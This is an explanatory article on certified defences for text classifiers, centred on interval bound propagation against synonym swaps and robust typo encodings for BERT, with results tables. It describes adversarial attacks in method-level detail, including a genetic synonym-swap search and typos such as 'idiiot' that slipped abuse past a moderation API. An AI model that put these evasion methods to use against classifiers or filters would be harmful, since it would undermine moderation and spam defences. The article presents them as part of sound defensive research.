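# Aditi Raghunathan's work on guaranteed robustness of text classifiers to word substitutions and typos

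## What it means to guarantee that a text classifier cannot be fooled

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of categories, such as positive or negative for a film review, or spam or not spam for an e-mail. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from examples labelled with the right answer. Small changes of wording can make them err. One network, trained in the ordinary way, correctly classified a review as negative when it contained the words "I've finally found a movie worse than", but as positive when "found" was changed to "discovered". *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) reports this example. It is one of two papers that Aditi Raghunathan co-wrote as a doctoral student at Stanford University on classifiers that come with a proof against such failures.

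The 2019 paper deals with an attacker who may replace any or all of the words in a text with similar ones. The goal was to train models that no combination of these replacements could mislead, and to prove this for each text with interval bound propagation, which carries upper and lower limits through a network. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) deals with an attacker who may put a typo into every word. Its defence is a fixed step that simplifies the text before it reaches the model. The aim was for developers to build this step once and reuse it across tasks and with any model, including BERT, a widely used language model that earlier methods of proof could not handle.

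Robin Jia led the first paper, with Raghunathan, Kerem Göksel and Percy Liang as co-authors. Erik Jones led the second, and a footnote lists Jia and Raghunathan as equal contributors. Jones was an undergraduate at the time, according to Jia's doctoral thesis, *Building Robust Natural Language Processing Systems* (2020), which covers both projects.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation set

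An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong, even though the right answer has not changed. The recent wave of research on them began with images. In a well-known illustration that Jia reproduces, a network identifies a panda with 58% confidence, but after a change to the pixels too faint for a person to see, it labels the image a gibbon with 99% confidence. In text, a reader can see every swapped word and typo, so the requirement is instead that a person would still give the altered text the same label.

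Spammers have reason to look for such texts to get past filters, as do users who want to get abuse past moderation. Jia cites a test in which Google's Perspective API, a service for detecting hateful speech, failed to recognise abuse when "idiot" was changed to "idiiot". Jia also cites an experiment in which a BERT classifier's accuracy on a sentiment task fell from 90.3% to 45.8% when an attacker could introduce one single-character typo into each text. Larger models still have this problem. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which replacing "thoughtful" with the near-synonym "polite" in a sentence about an airline's response to delayed flights flips a large language model's verdict.

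To prove anything about an attacker, one must first define exactly what the attacker may do. A text's perturbation set contains every version of it that the attacker may produce. Jia and colleagues give each position in the text a list of permitted words, which always includes the original word. The attacker picks one word from each list independently, so if the lists hold k₁, k₂, …, k_L words, the set contains k₁ × k₂ × … × k_L versions.

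That product grows quickly. With three substitutes for each word, plus the word itself, a sentence of ten words has 4^10 versions, or about a million. A sentence of twenty words has about a trillion. Reviews from the film website IMDB can run to hundreds of words. Many of those words have no permitted substitute, but the median review in the 2019 paper still has 10^31 versions, and the largest count is 10^271. A computer that tested a billion versions every second would need some 300 trillion years for the median review. The number of versions grows even faster with typos. Under the rules of the 2020 paper, the four words "the movie was miserable" have 431,842,320 permitted versions.

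The same growth undermines the obvious remedy of adding altered texts to the training data. Jia and colleagues tried this with four random variants of each training example. Four is very few when there are 10^31 possibilities, and an attacker can pick one that the model has never seen.

Whoever chooses the perturbation set must also judge that the permitted changes preserve the text's correct label, and no proof can check that judgement. If a list allowed "good" to become "bad", a classifier that kept its original label after the change would be wrong, and proving it robust would prove that it makes this mistake. Jia and colleagues chose lists for which the altered text is likely to be grammatical and keep its label, but they don't claim that it always will.

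### Four kinds of accuracy

There are several ways to score a classifier once the perturbation set is fixed. In what follows, f(x) is the classifier's answer to a text x, y is the correct label, and B(x) is the perturbation set.

Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test examples for which f(x) = y. Robust accuracy is the share for which the classifier outputs y on every version in B(x), so a single misclassified version among 10^31 makes the example count as an error. Both papers focus on robust accuracy, but nobody can compute it for most models, for the reason just given.

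Attack accuracy is a substitute that anyone can measure. A search program looks through part of B(x) for a version that the classifier gets wrong, and attack accuracy is the share of examples where the classifier is still right on the version the search returns. The 2019 paper searches with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of 60 altered reviews and alters and recombines them over 40 rounds. Certified accuracy is the share of test examples for which there is a proof, called a certificate, that the classifier is right on every version in B(x).

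These three scores always fall in the same order:

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ attack accuracy

If there is a proof that the classifier labels every version of an example correctly, then the example counts towards robust accuracy. If the classifier labels every version correctly, it also correctly labels the one that the search found, so each robust example counts towards attack accuracy. Neither implication holds in reverse. Robust accuracy also cannot exceed standard accuracy, because B(x) includes the original text.

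Nobody can measure robust accuracy directly, but it lies between certified accuracy and attack accuracy. On 1,000 IMDB test reviews, the best model in the 2019 paper had a certified accuracy of 74.2% and an attack accuracy of 75.0%. The difference is only eight reviews, which the search failed to break and the proof method failed to certify.

### Why surviving an attack is weak evidence

Without a certified score, the attack score shows only that one search failed, and a better search can lower it. Jia and colleagues point to an earlier attempt to train text models against a fast search for harmful character changes. A slower, more thorough search still fooled those models. Image researchers had already had the same problem on a larger scale. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine published defences that offered no proof,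 and their new attacks broke six completely and one in part.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner left two defences with proofs out of that test. One was from *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018). That paper describes the succession of defences and stronger attacks as an "arms race", and proposes to escape it by calculating an upper limit on the damage that any attack of a given kind could do, instead of scoring a model against particular attacks.

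For an image x, let f(x) now be the score of a wrong answer minus the score of the right one, so that the network errs when f is above zero. The attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. The highest value of f the attacker can reach is too hard to compute, so Raghunathan and colleagues looked for an upper bound on it. One such bound is f(x) plus ε times the steepest slope of f anywhere in the attacker's range, where the slope adds up the effects of all the pixels. The steepest slope is also hard to find, so they replaced that problem with a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently and whose answer, in this case, cannot be lower than the true one. If the resulting upper bound on f is below zero for every wrong answer, no attack within the limit can succeed on that image.

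On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, their network misclassified 4.2% of the unaltered test images, so its standard accuracy was 95.8%. They proved that no attack, present or future, could raise the error on those images above 35% by shifting each pixel by at most 0.1. The network's certified accuracy was therefore 65%.

The same paper explains why it helps to train on the ceiling as well as report it. Training against one particular attack lowers an estimate of the worst case that may be too low. The training then tends to drift towards networks for which the estimate is far too low, because those look best. A ceiling can err only by being too high, which makes a network look worse than it is, so training moves away from networks where the ceiling is far too high. The 2019 text paper also trains on a ceiling.

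This first method covered only networks with a single hidden layer. Later the same year, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, derived a tighter ceiling for any network built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. The new method gave meaningful guarantees even for three networks that had not been trained with it in mind. Jia and colleagues name the first of these image papers as an inspiration for their work on text, though they took their technique from a different group of image researchers. According to Jia, a new technique was welcome because the early certified defences worked only for networks of very constrained design and size.

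Raghunathan worked on proofs of this kind throughout her doctorate under Liang, which followed a first degree at IIT Madras. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018) lists her as one of seven fellows chosen that year from more than 180 applicants. The programme is for doctoral students who want to make the long-term, large-scale effects of AI central to their research. The announcement describes her interest as making machine learning "provably reliable and fair, especially in the presence of adversaries". Both text papers acknowledge this fellowship and a Google PhD fellowship as her support.

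Raghunathan explains her motive in the abstract of her thesis, *Adversarially robust machine learning with guarantees* (2021). Benchmarks, she argues, test a system on data very like its training data, whereas a self-driving car meets unexpected construction zones and other systems meet attackers who choose their inputs strategically. As such systems come into wide use, she wants models that are "guaranteed to work well across a wide range of inputs". According to Schmidt Sciences' short biography, *Aditi Raghunathan*, she won Stanford's Arthur Samuel Best Thesis Award and is now an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University.

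### What a certificate proves

A certificate for text covers one example, a text x with its correct label y. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026), a recent paper in the same line of work, states the guarantee for a classifier f as f(x′) = f(x) = y for every x′ in the perturbation set of x. The answer stays correct under any change in that set, but the certificate does not apply to changes outside it. A review that is provably safe from word swaps may still be misclassified if a sentence or a typo is added.

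Since nobody can check 10^31 cases, Jia and colleagues prove the statement indirectly. They compute a range of outcomes that is certain to contain everything the permitted versions could produce, and usually contains some outcomes that none of them produces. If even the worst outcome in this range is a correct answer, the classifier is correct on every permitted version. If the range includes an error, that error may not come from any permitted version. A missing certificate is therefore no evidence that the classifier can be fooled on that example, and certified accuracy may be far below robust accuracy. Jones and colleagues avoid this problem because their simplifying step usually leaves so few distinct inputs that they can test each one, which gives them the exact robust accuracy instead of a lower limit.

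In both papers the proof starts from a clean text whose label the researchers know. A deployed system receives an unlabelled message that someone may already have altered. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a critique of certified defences in general, argue that this difference is easy to overlook. A certification procedure can show that further small changes to the incoming message would not change the model's verdict, but a message that has already fooled the model can pass the same check. Even if the original text is among the variants that the check covers, the result shows only that the original and the altered message receive the same verdict, which may be wrong for both.

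Cullen and colleagues give the extreme example of a classifier that returns the same answer for every input. Every input passes the check, but the classifier is useless. The definition in the 2019 paper also requires the answer to match the label y, so a constant classifier would be certified only on reviews with that label. This requirement can be checked on a test set, where the labels are known, but not on new reviews whose labels the classifier has to predict.

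Suppose that a review site installs the model with a certified accuracy of 74.2%, meaning that 742 of the 1,000 test reviews have a certificate. If an incoming message began as a text that would have a certificate, and its sender made only permitted swaps, the model classifies it correctly, but the site cannot tell whether those conditions hold. The site also cannot treat the figure as a 74% chance that any given message is safe, because it is an average over ordinary reviews and an attacker does not have to send one. Someone who wants a hostile review to pass as a friendly one can write several drafts and keep the one that the classifier gets wrong.

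## Word substitutions: proving robustness with interval bounds

### Which words the attacker may swap

The lists of permitted words in the 2019 paper come from an attack that Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues described in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018). The attack tries to fool a classifier by replacing words with near-synonyms, using only the answers and confidence scores the classifier returns. In one negative review, it changed "terrible" to "horrific" twice and to "horrifying" once, "considered" to "regarded", and "kids" to "youngsters", and the classifier then labelled the review positive. The attack could change at most a fifth of the words in a review, and it succeeded on 97% of 1,000 IMDB reviews that the classifier had originally labelled correctly. Twenty volunteers labelled 100 of the altered reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original label.

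The attack finds substitutes using word vectors, the lists of numbers that models use to represent words. Words that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar vectors, even opposites such as "good" and "bad". Alzantot and colleagues therefore adjusted their vectors with a method from *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (2016) that pushes antonyms apart. A word's candidate substitutes are its eight nearest neighbours among the adjusted vectors, excluding any beyond a set distance. A language model, which estimates how probable a string of words is, then filters out candidates that do not fit the context.

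Jia and colleagues changed this scheme in three ways. In the original attack, words change one at a time, and each swap starts from the current text. The same word can therefore change repeatedly and drift from its original meaning, and a swap in one place can permit or rule out swaps elsewhere. First, they fixed the list for every position in advance, using the original text, and allowed one swap per position. This makes the lists independent of one another, as the proof requires. Second, they used a faster language model that takes in six words on either side of the swap instead of one, and ruled out any swap that lowers the log-probability of that passage by more than 5. Third, they applied this filter only at test time. During training the attacker could use every neighbour, so that the classifier would not specialise in the swaps that one particular language model permits. They set no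 cap on the share of words that may change.

The adjusted vectors cover 50,000 words, of which 24,389 have no neighbour close enough to serve as a substitute. Words outside this vocabulary have no substitutes either, which means a model can reach a high certified accuracy by relying on words that the attacker cannot change. Jia and colleagues considered this a poor strategy for robustness in general, so they deleted all words outside the vocabulary from the IMDB reviews before the model processed them. This only partly solves the problem, since nearly half of the words inside the vocabulary also have no substitutes.

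### Interval arithmetic and its use on images

Interval bound propagation (IBP) uses interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers, to avoid testing each version of a text separately. If x lies between 1 and 2 and y lies between 3 and 5, then x + y lies between 4 and 7. A neural network is a long chain of such simple operations, so IBP can start with a range for each input and compute a range for every later number, up to the output.

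Two papers from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, developed this idea for image classifiers. Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018), in *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*, used interval limits as part of a method in which a second network learned to produce the proofs. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, then found that the simple limits could do better on their own. They guaranteed an error of at most 2.92% on the MNIST digits when an attacker may shift each pixel by up to 0.1, compared with at most 35% for the first method of Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang.

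The calculation also takes little compute, about as much as running the network twice. However, the ranges can grow much too wide as they pass through an ordinary network, so Gowal and colleagues trained the network to keep them narrow. To test how well this worked, they compared the interval limits with those from a slow solver that searches for the exact answer. For pixel shifts of up to 0.3, the intervals guaranteed an error of at most 8.21%, and the solver could lower this only to 8.05%.

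### Interval rules for text

An attacker who alters an image can choose any value within a continuous range, whereas a word can only change into one of a few other words. Jia and colleagues turn this choice into ranges by drawing a box around the vectors of the permitted words. Let φ(w) be the vector of word w, and φ(w)ⱼ its j-th number. For each position in the text, the lower and upper limits of the j-th number are

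ℓⱼ = the smallest φ(w)ⱼ among the permitted words w

uⱼ = the largest φ(w)ⱼ among the permitted words w

These limits define the smallest axis-aligned box that contains all the permitted vectors. Each type of operation in the network then needs its own rule for computing limits on its output from the limits on its inputs.

A linear layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, then adds the results and a constant. The sum is largest when every input with a positive weight is at its upper limit and every input with a negative weight is at its lower limit, and smallest when these limits are swapped. Networks also use monotonic functions, such as the ReLU, whose result never falls as the input rises. Applying such a function to the input's lower and upper limits gives the lower and upper limits of the result.

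Gowal and colleagues had already worked out these two rules, which are enough for a convolutional network (CNN). On text, a CNN applies the same small set of weights to each short run of neighbouring words. Two other designs that were common in language processing, LSTMs and attention layers, need further rules. An LSTM processes a text word by word and updates a memory as it goes, using "gates" that multiply one computed number by another to control how much of the memory to keep. An attention layer calculates how relevant each word is to each other word and uses the results as weights. Both designs multiply two numbers that each have a range, and attention also uses the softmax function, which converts a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

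Jia and colleagues derived the missing rules. If x lies between ℓ₁ and u₁, and y between ℓ₂ and u₂, then the smallest and largest values of xy are always among the four corner products ℓ₁ℓ₂, ℓ₁u₂, u₁ℓ₂ and u₁u₂. For ranges of −1 to 2 and 3 to 4, for instance, the corner products are −3, −4, 6 and 8, so xy lies between −4 and 8. The weight that softmax gives to item c is largest when the score of c is as high as possible and all other scores are as low as possible:

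upper limit = exp(u_c) / (exp(u_c) + the sum of exp(ℓⱼ) over all other items j)

Swapping u and ℓ gives the lower limit. With these additions, IBP could produce certificates for LSTMs, attention models, and any other network built from the same operations.

### A worked example

In a made-up example, a model represents each word by two numbers and receives the review "good film". The attacker may change "good" to "fine" or "decent", and "film" to "movie".

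| Word | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| good | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| fine | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| decent | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| film | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| movie | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The model averages the vectors of the two words to get h₁ and h₂, then calculates the score 2h₁ − h₂ − 0.2. A positive score means a good review. The original text has h₁ = 0.6 and h₂ = 0.25, so it scores 0.75 and the model classifies it correctly.

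The box for the first position runs from 0.5 to 1.0 in the first number and from 0.1 to 0.4 in the second. The box for the second position runs from 0.2 to 0.3 and from 0.1 to 0.3. Averaging the limits puts h₁ between 0.35 and 0.65, and h₂ between 0.1 and 0.35. The score is lowest when h₁ is as small and h₂ as large as possible, so its lower limit is 2 × 0.35 − 0.35 − 0.2 = 0.15. This is above zero, so the model has a certificate for the review.

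With only six versions, one can also check them all. The lowest score is 0.25, for "fine film", so the interval limit was 0.1 lower than necessary. This happened because, in the box around "good", "fine" and "decent", the calculation combined the lowest first number (0.5, from "decent") with the highest second number (0.4, from "fine"). The point (0.5, 0.4) is a corner of the box, but no word has that vector.

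Now suppose the model subtracts 0.4 instead of 0.2. The true worst score is 0.05, so the model still classifies all six versions of the review correctly. But the interval limit is −0.05, so the proof fails and the model's robustness on this review can't be certified.

### Training the network to be provable

In a real network such gaps build up from layer to layer, and for a network with ordinary training the final range is usually too wide to prove anything. Jia and colleagues therefore followed the image researchers and made the limit part of the training. Training normally reduces a loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. IBP supplies an upper limit on how high the loss could go under any permitted swaps. For each training example, the new objective is

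(1 − κ) × loss on the original text + κ × upper limit on the loss

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of the guarantee. It rose during training to 0.8 for the IMDB models.

The boxes also grew during training. Each began as a single point, the vector of the original word, and expanded steadily to full size. Halfway through the expansion, the first number of "good" in the example would range from 0.75 to 1.0 instead of from 0.5 to 1.0. Gowal and colleagues had found this kind of gradual start necessary for images. For text, in tests on 1,000 reviews set aside for development, with κ at its final value throughout, it raised the CNN's certified accuracy from 65.3% to 74.5%, but the LSTM's only from 62.0% to 63.0%.

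Another addition, an extra layer in the network, mattered more. The classifiers read GloVe vectors, a widely used set, but the permitted swaps are defined by the adjusted vectors. Two words that are neighbours in the adjusted set may be far apart in GloVe, which makes the box large. Jia and colleagues passed each GloVe vector through the extra layer, which was trained with the rest of the network, and drew the boxes around the results. Without this layer, or with the boxes drawn before it, they could not train a CNN to a certified accuracy above 52.2% on the development reviews.

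The worked example shows why such a layer helps. Suppose the layer replaces each vector with a single number, twice the first entry minus the second. "Good", "fine" and "decent" become 1.8, 0.8 and 0.9, while "film" and "movie" become 0.1 and 0.5. Both ends of each range now belong to actual words. The lowest possible average is (0.8 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.45, and subtracting 0.2 gives 0.25, which equals the true worst score. In the trained CNN, the layer made the boxes smaller for 78.2% of the words that have substitutes, compared with 54.5% after ordinary training.

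### Results on reviews and sentence pairs

Jia and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. One was to label IMDB reviews as positive or negative. The other used sentence pairs from the SNLI dataset, which a model must label by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The attacker could alter only the second sentence. Alzantot and colleagues had shown that changing one word there can change the label. Their model correctly labeled a sentence about a runner striving for the finish line as implying "A runner wants to head for the finish line", but labeled the pair a contradiction after "racer" replaced "runner".

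Jia and colleagues measured attack accuracy using the genetic search of Alzantot and colleagues. In each round, the search favours the texts that bring the model closest to a wrong answer. It combines pairs of these texts by taking each word at random from one or the other, then swaps another word. Jia and colleagues computed certified accuracy using IBP.

The table gives attack accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in per cent, for 1,000 IMDB test reviews and all 9,824 SNLI test pairs. The bag-of-words models average or add up the word vectors and ignore word order. Data augmentation adds random variants to the training data.

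| Task and model | Standard training | Data augmentation | Robust training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, bag of words | 9.6 / 0.8 | 34.6 / 3.5 | 70.5 / 68.9 |
| IMDB, CNN | 7.9 / 0.1 | 35.2 / 0.3 | 75.0 / 74.2 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 6.9 / 0.0 | 33.0 / 0.0 | 64.7 / 63.0 |
| SNLI, bag of words | 40.5 / 2.3 | 68.5 / 7.7 | 75.0 / 72.7 |
| SNLI, attention | 40.3 / 1.4 | 70.8 / 1.4 | 73.7 / 72.4 |

The abstract on the paper's ACL Anthology page lists accuracy under attack on IMDB as 12% for standard training and 41% for data augmentation. The published paper lists 8% and 35%, which match its tables.

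On IMDB, robust training more than doubled the CNN's accuracy under attack compared with data augmentation. The certified scores of the other two training methods may understate their robustness, because interval bounds are loose for networks that were not trained with them. For example, the true robust accuracy of the CNN trained with data augmentation lies somewhere between its certified score of 0.3% and its accuracy under attack of 35.2%.

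The advantage was much smaller on SNLI, where data augmentation brought the attention model to within three points of robust training under attack. The main benefit of robust training for that model was therefore the proof of robustness. The SNLI sentences that the attacker may alter average only nine words, so they have far fewer possible versions than a review does, and random copies cover a larger share of them.

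Robust training lowered accuracy on ordinary text from 89% to 81% for the IMDB CNN and from 83% to 79% for the SNLI bag-of-words model. The robust CNN fit even its training data poorly, with 86% accuracy, and making the network deeper or wider did not help. Jia and colleagues suggested that better optimisation or tighter bounds might.

Before the attack, the CNN with standard training had been more than 70% confident of the right answer on 92% of the reviews where the attack succeeded. For the robust CNN the share was 14%, so most of its failures were on reviews it had already been unsure about. When the attack succeeded against the robust model, it changed only a couple of words, whereas against the other models it often succeeded by changing many.

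Once a model is trained, certificates are quick to compute. Certifying 1,000 reviews with the robust CNN took 5 seconds, while running the genetic attack on the same reviews took more than three hours. Each pass through the data took two to four times as long in robust training as in standard training.

The LSTM did worst of the three IMDB models. It processes a review in a long chain of steps, and the looseness of the bounds can multiply along the chain. To test whether a provably robust LSTM could retain information over such a chain, Jia and colleagues built an artificial task in which the model decides whether the first and last words of a sequence are the same, while an attacker can replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary. The LSTM reached 100% certified accuracy, though on sequences of at most ten words.

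### A parallel study of synonyms and typos

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues at DeepMind applied IBP to text in the same year, in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019). They considered an attacker who could make up to δ changes, typically two or three. Each change replaced either a word with a synonym or a character with one next to it on the keyboard.

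To account for the limit of δ swaps, Huang and colleagues used a simplex, which is tighter than a separate box for each position because the boxes together also cover texts in which every word has changed. They took every text that differs from the original by one swap and multiplied its difference from the original by δ. The resulting points and the original are the corners of the simplex. Any combination of up to δ swaps is a weighted average of these corners, so the simplex contains every permitted text. When δ is 2, for example, the total change from two swaps, d₁ + d₂, is the average of 2d₁ and 2d₂. Passing each corner through the first layer gives the starting limits, and ordinary IBP carries them through the remaining layers.

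The small budget also let Huang and colleagues measure robust accuracy exactly. No sentence in their film-review test set had more than about 1.4 million versions with up to three typos, so they could test every version. They compared IBP with adversarial training, which uses a fast attack to find harmful changes during training and teaches the model to resist them. The adversarially trained model scored 74.9% against that attack, but its robust accuracy was only 25.8%. The IBP model scored 73.1% on both measures, though IBP training lowered standard accuracy from 79.8% to 74.2%.

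With synonyms, the difference nearly disappeared. No sentence had more than 5,136 versions, and robust accuracy was 76.5% with IBP, 74.6% with adversarial training and 69.8% with ordinary training. The contrast between IMDB and SNLI also suggests that training on a proved bound helps most when the attacker has too many options for a search or a random sample to cover.

Huang and colleagues also confirmed that the positions of the word vectors matter. When they replaced GloVe with vectors adjusted to bring synonyms closer together, IBP could prove robustness for many more sentences, even without robust training. However, they tested only shallow CNNs and expected the bounds to become looser in deeper networks.

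## Typos: mapping misspelled words to shared codes

### From correcting typos to coding them

BERT is much deeper than the networks that researchers certified in 2019, and depth alone makes interval bounds loose. It also uses non-monotonic functions and breaks unfamiliar words into pieces, so a typo can change the length of its input. Even where certifiably robust training works, developers must repeat it for every new task and model. Jones and colleagues wanted to avoid these limits.

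Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) had already described a reusable defence against typos in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, which puts a typo corrector in front of the classifier. The corrector represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters in between. It uses the whole sentence to guess the intended word from a list of 10,000. One typo per text cut BERT's accuracy to 45.8%, and the corrector brought it back up to 75%.

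The most accurate corrector protected BERT less well than a cruder one. The accurate one passed any word it didn't recognise to a second corrector with a larger vocabulary, and it got 6.9% of words wrong. The cruder one replaced unrecognised words with "a" and got 10.6% wrong. Under attack, BERT scored 73% with the first and 75% with the second. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to what they call sensitivity, which is the number of different outputs that a word's possible typos produce, divided by the number of typos. Each additional output gives an attacker another chance to find an input that the classifier gets wrong. Sensitivity was 14.7% for the more accurate corrector and 11.3% for the cruder one.

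The robust encoding (RobEn) of Jones and colleagues mainly aims to map each word and its typos to as few codes as possible. It doesn't try to recover the intended word, and the classifier learns to work with the codes.

### The permitted typos

The attacker may make one change in every word by inserting a lowercase letter, deleting or replacing a letter, or swapping two neighbouring letters. The first and last letters must stay the same, because research on reading suggests that people can still understand words whose inner letters are jumbled. "Movie" can become "mvie", but "the" cannot become "th".

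For the word "the", these rules allow 51 different insertions, one deletion and 25 replacements, which makes 78 versions including the unchanged word. There are also 78 versions of "was", 182 of "movie" and 390 of "miserable", and multiplying the four numbers gives the 431,842,320 versions of "the movie was miserable". Pruthi and colleagues had allowed typos in at most two words per text. Under that limit, the film reviews in SST-2, a standard sentiment dataset, have an average of 5 million versions each, compared with 10^97 when every word can have a typo.

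These altered texts must keep their meaning. When Pruthi and colleagues had people read 50 reviews in which typos had fooled a model, 48 had kept their sentiment. Jones and colleagues report no such test for reviews with a typo in every word.

### Which words must share a code

If a word and all its typos have the same code, the classifier receives the same input whichever one the attacker chooses, so its answer cannot change. But different words can share typos. Jones and colleagues illustrate this with "at", "aunt", "abet", "about" and "abrupt". Inserting a letter turns "at" into "aut", and deleting one turns "aunt" into "aut". The code for "aut" can match the codes of both words only if "at" and "aunt" have the same code.

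Other typos link the remaining words. "Aet" can be a typo of "at" or "abet", "abot" of "abet" or "about", and "aboupt" of "about" or "abrupt". Full protection therefore requires a single code for all five words, even though "at" and "about" share no typo. The classifier could then no longer tell "at" from "about".

The example shows how stability conflicts with fidelity. Stability means that altered versions of a text should share an encoding, and fidelity means that different texts should remain distinguishable. Giving every word the same code would be perfectly stable but useless, because the classifier couldn't tell words apart, while giving each word its own code would keep words distinct but add no robustness to typos.

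The simpler of the paper's two constructions is designed mainly for stability. It takes 100,000 frequent English words, links any two that share a typo, and assigns one code to each connected component, a group of words linked directly or through other words. Since typos never change the first or last letter, all words in a group have the same first letter and the same last letter. The shared codes lose some distinctions between words. For example, "form" and "from" must share a code because a single swap turns one into the other.

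Each group's code is its most frequent word, which lets BERT use what it has already learned about English. A string outside the vocabulary takes the code of the most frequent word it could be a typo of, so "aet" takes the code of "at" rather than that of "abet". If it could not be a typo of any word in the vocabulary, it gets a general code for unknown words. Jones and colleagues use the marker that stands for a hidden word in BERT's training as this code.

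### Balancing stability and fidelity

The other construction gives up a little stability to keep more words apart. It needs a score for each aim. For a division C of the vocabulary into clusters, where each cluster has one code, the stability score is

Stab(C) = − the sum over all words w of ρ(w) × |B(w)|

Here ρ(w) is the relative frequency of w in ordinary English, and |B(w)| is the number of different codes that w and its typos can receive. The best possible score is −1, which occurs when every word shares a single code with all its typos.

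The fidelity score is

Fid(C) = − the sum over all words w of ρ(w) × ‖v(w) − μ(w)‖²

where v(w) is a list of zeros with a single 1 in the place reserved for w, and μ(w) is the average of these lists over the cluster that contains w, weighted by frequency. If every word has its own cluster, the score is 0. Merging two single words with frequencies p and q lowers it by 2pq/(p + q). For two words that each make up 1% of all text, the loss is 0.01. If one of them is a hundred times rarer, the loss is only about 0.0002. The reasoning is that a classifier will learn to treat a shared code like the common word, so only the few texts with the rare word suffer.

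A weight γ between 0 and 1 combines the two scores:

Φ(C) = γ × Fid(C) + (1 − γ) × Stab(C)

The method, agglomerative clustering, starts with each word in its own cluster. It repeatedly merges the two linked clusters whose union improves Φ most, and stops when no merger improves it. Jones and colleagues set γ to 0.3, which gave the highest robust accuracy on reviews set aside for development.

The paper contradicts itself about whether a lower or higher Φ is better. The main text gives the goal as minimising Φ but then describes mergers that increase it, while the appendix describes an algorithm that minimises it. Jia's thesis repeats the contradiction. Both scores are negative, and higher values are better, so Φ should be maximised for the method to work as the paper describes.

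With γ at 0.3, two words that share typos only with each other always merge, because the weighted gain in stability is at least 0.7q and the weighted loss of fidelity is less than 0.6q, where q is the frequency of the rarer word. Clusters that share typos therefore stay apart only in longer chains, such as the one in which "abet" links "at" and "about". Suppose that "at" makes up 0.5% of all text, "about" 0.2% and "abet" a millionth. Joining the clusters of "at" and "about" would give all typos of "abet" the same code, but this would raise stability by only about a millionth and lower fidelity by about 0.003. The method therefore keeps the clusters apart, and only the rare "abet" has typos with different codes.

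### How robust accuracy becomes exact

Suppose that one word in a sentence can receive two codes, depending on the typo, and every other word only one. The classifier can then receive only two different inputs, however many misspelled versions the sentence has, so running it twice gives its prediction for every version. For "the movie was miserable", a program has to look up the codes of 78 + 182 + 78 + 390 = 728 strings and then run the classifier once for each possible combination of codes. This method doesn't need interval bounds, and it works regardless of the classifier's internal structure.

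With agglomerative clusters, 66% of SST-2 reviews have a single encoding, so one run is enough. The share is 25% in RTE, which has longer texts. Connected components raise these shares to 87% and 40%. They do not reach 100% because real texts contain words outside the vocabulary, and, as Jia explains, a typo of such a word may also be a typo of a known word. Jones and colleagues counted any text with more than 10,000 possible encodings as an error without testing the encodings. Only 0.009% of test examples exceeded this limit, so the rule hardly affects the scores.

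The same enumeration works for an attacker who may alter only a few words. In all six tasks that Jones and colleagues tested, an attacker limited to four words could do as much damage as one who could alter every word. They write that earlier certification methods could not give tighter guarantees for such limited attackers, though the simplex that Huang and colleagues used in 2019 was designed to give them.

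### Results on six tasks

The tasks come from GLUE, a widely used collection of language-understanding tests. In MRPC and QQP, a model must decide whether two sentences or questions mean the same thing. In MNLI and RTE, it must decide whether one sentence implies another, and in QNLI, whether a sentence answers a question. Jones and colleagues built each encoding once and used it for all six tasks, but trained BERT separately on each task's encoded text.

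For the models without RobEn, they measured attack accuracy with a search that tried only a few typos per word. The table gives standard accuracy first, followed by attack accuracy for BERT alone and BERT with the typo corrector, and by robust accuracy for RobEn with agglomerative clusters. All figures are percentages.

| Task | Commonest label | BERT | BERT with typo corrector | BERT with RobEn |
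|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 50.9 | 93.8 / 8.7 | 89.6 / 53.2 | 83.1 / 80.7 |
| MRPC | 68.4 | 87.7 / 10.0 | 80.9 / 30.1 | 83.8 / 80.9 |
| QQP | 63.2 | 91.3 / 17.4 | 87.6 / 52.0 | 85.0 / 81.4 |
| MNLI | about 33 | 84.6 / 0.7 | 75.9 / 23.0 | 69.1 / 62.8 |
| QNLI | 50.5 | 88.6 / 0.7 | 80.5 / 32.3 | 76.6 / 71.9 |
| RTE | 52.7 | 71.1 / 1.8 | 54.9 / 21.3 | 59.2 / 49.8 |
| Average | about 53 | 86.2 / 6.6 | 78.2 / 35.3 | 76.1 / 71.3 |

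RobEn's average robust accuracy is 36 points above the typo corrector's attack accuracy. The true difference is probably larger, because a better search could lower the corrector's score. Training BERT on randomly misspelled copies of the texts helped little; its attack accuracy was 12.2%. Connected components reached a robust accuracy of 70.0%, close to that of agglomerative clusters, but their standard accuracy was 3.4 points lower.

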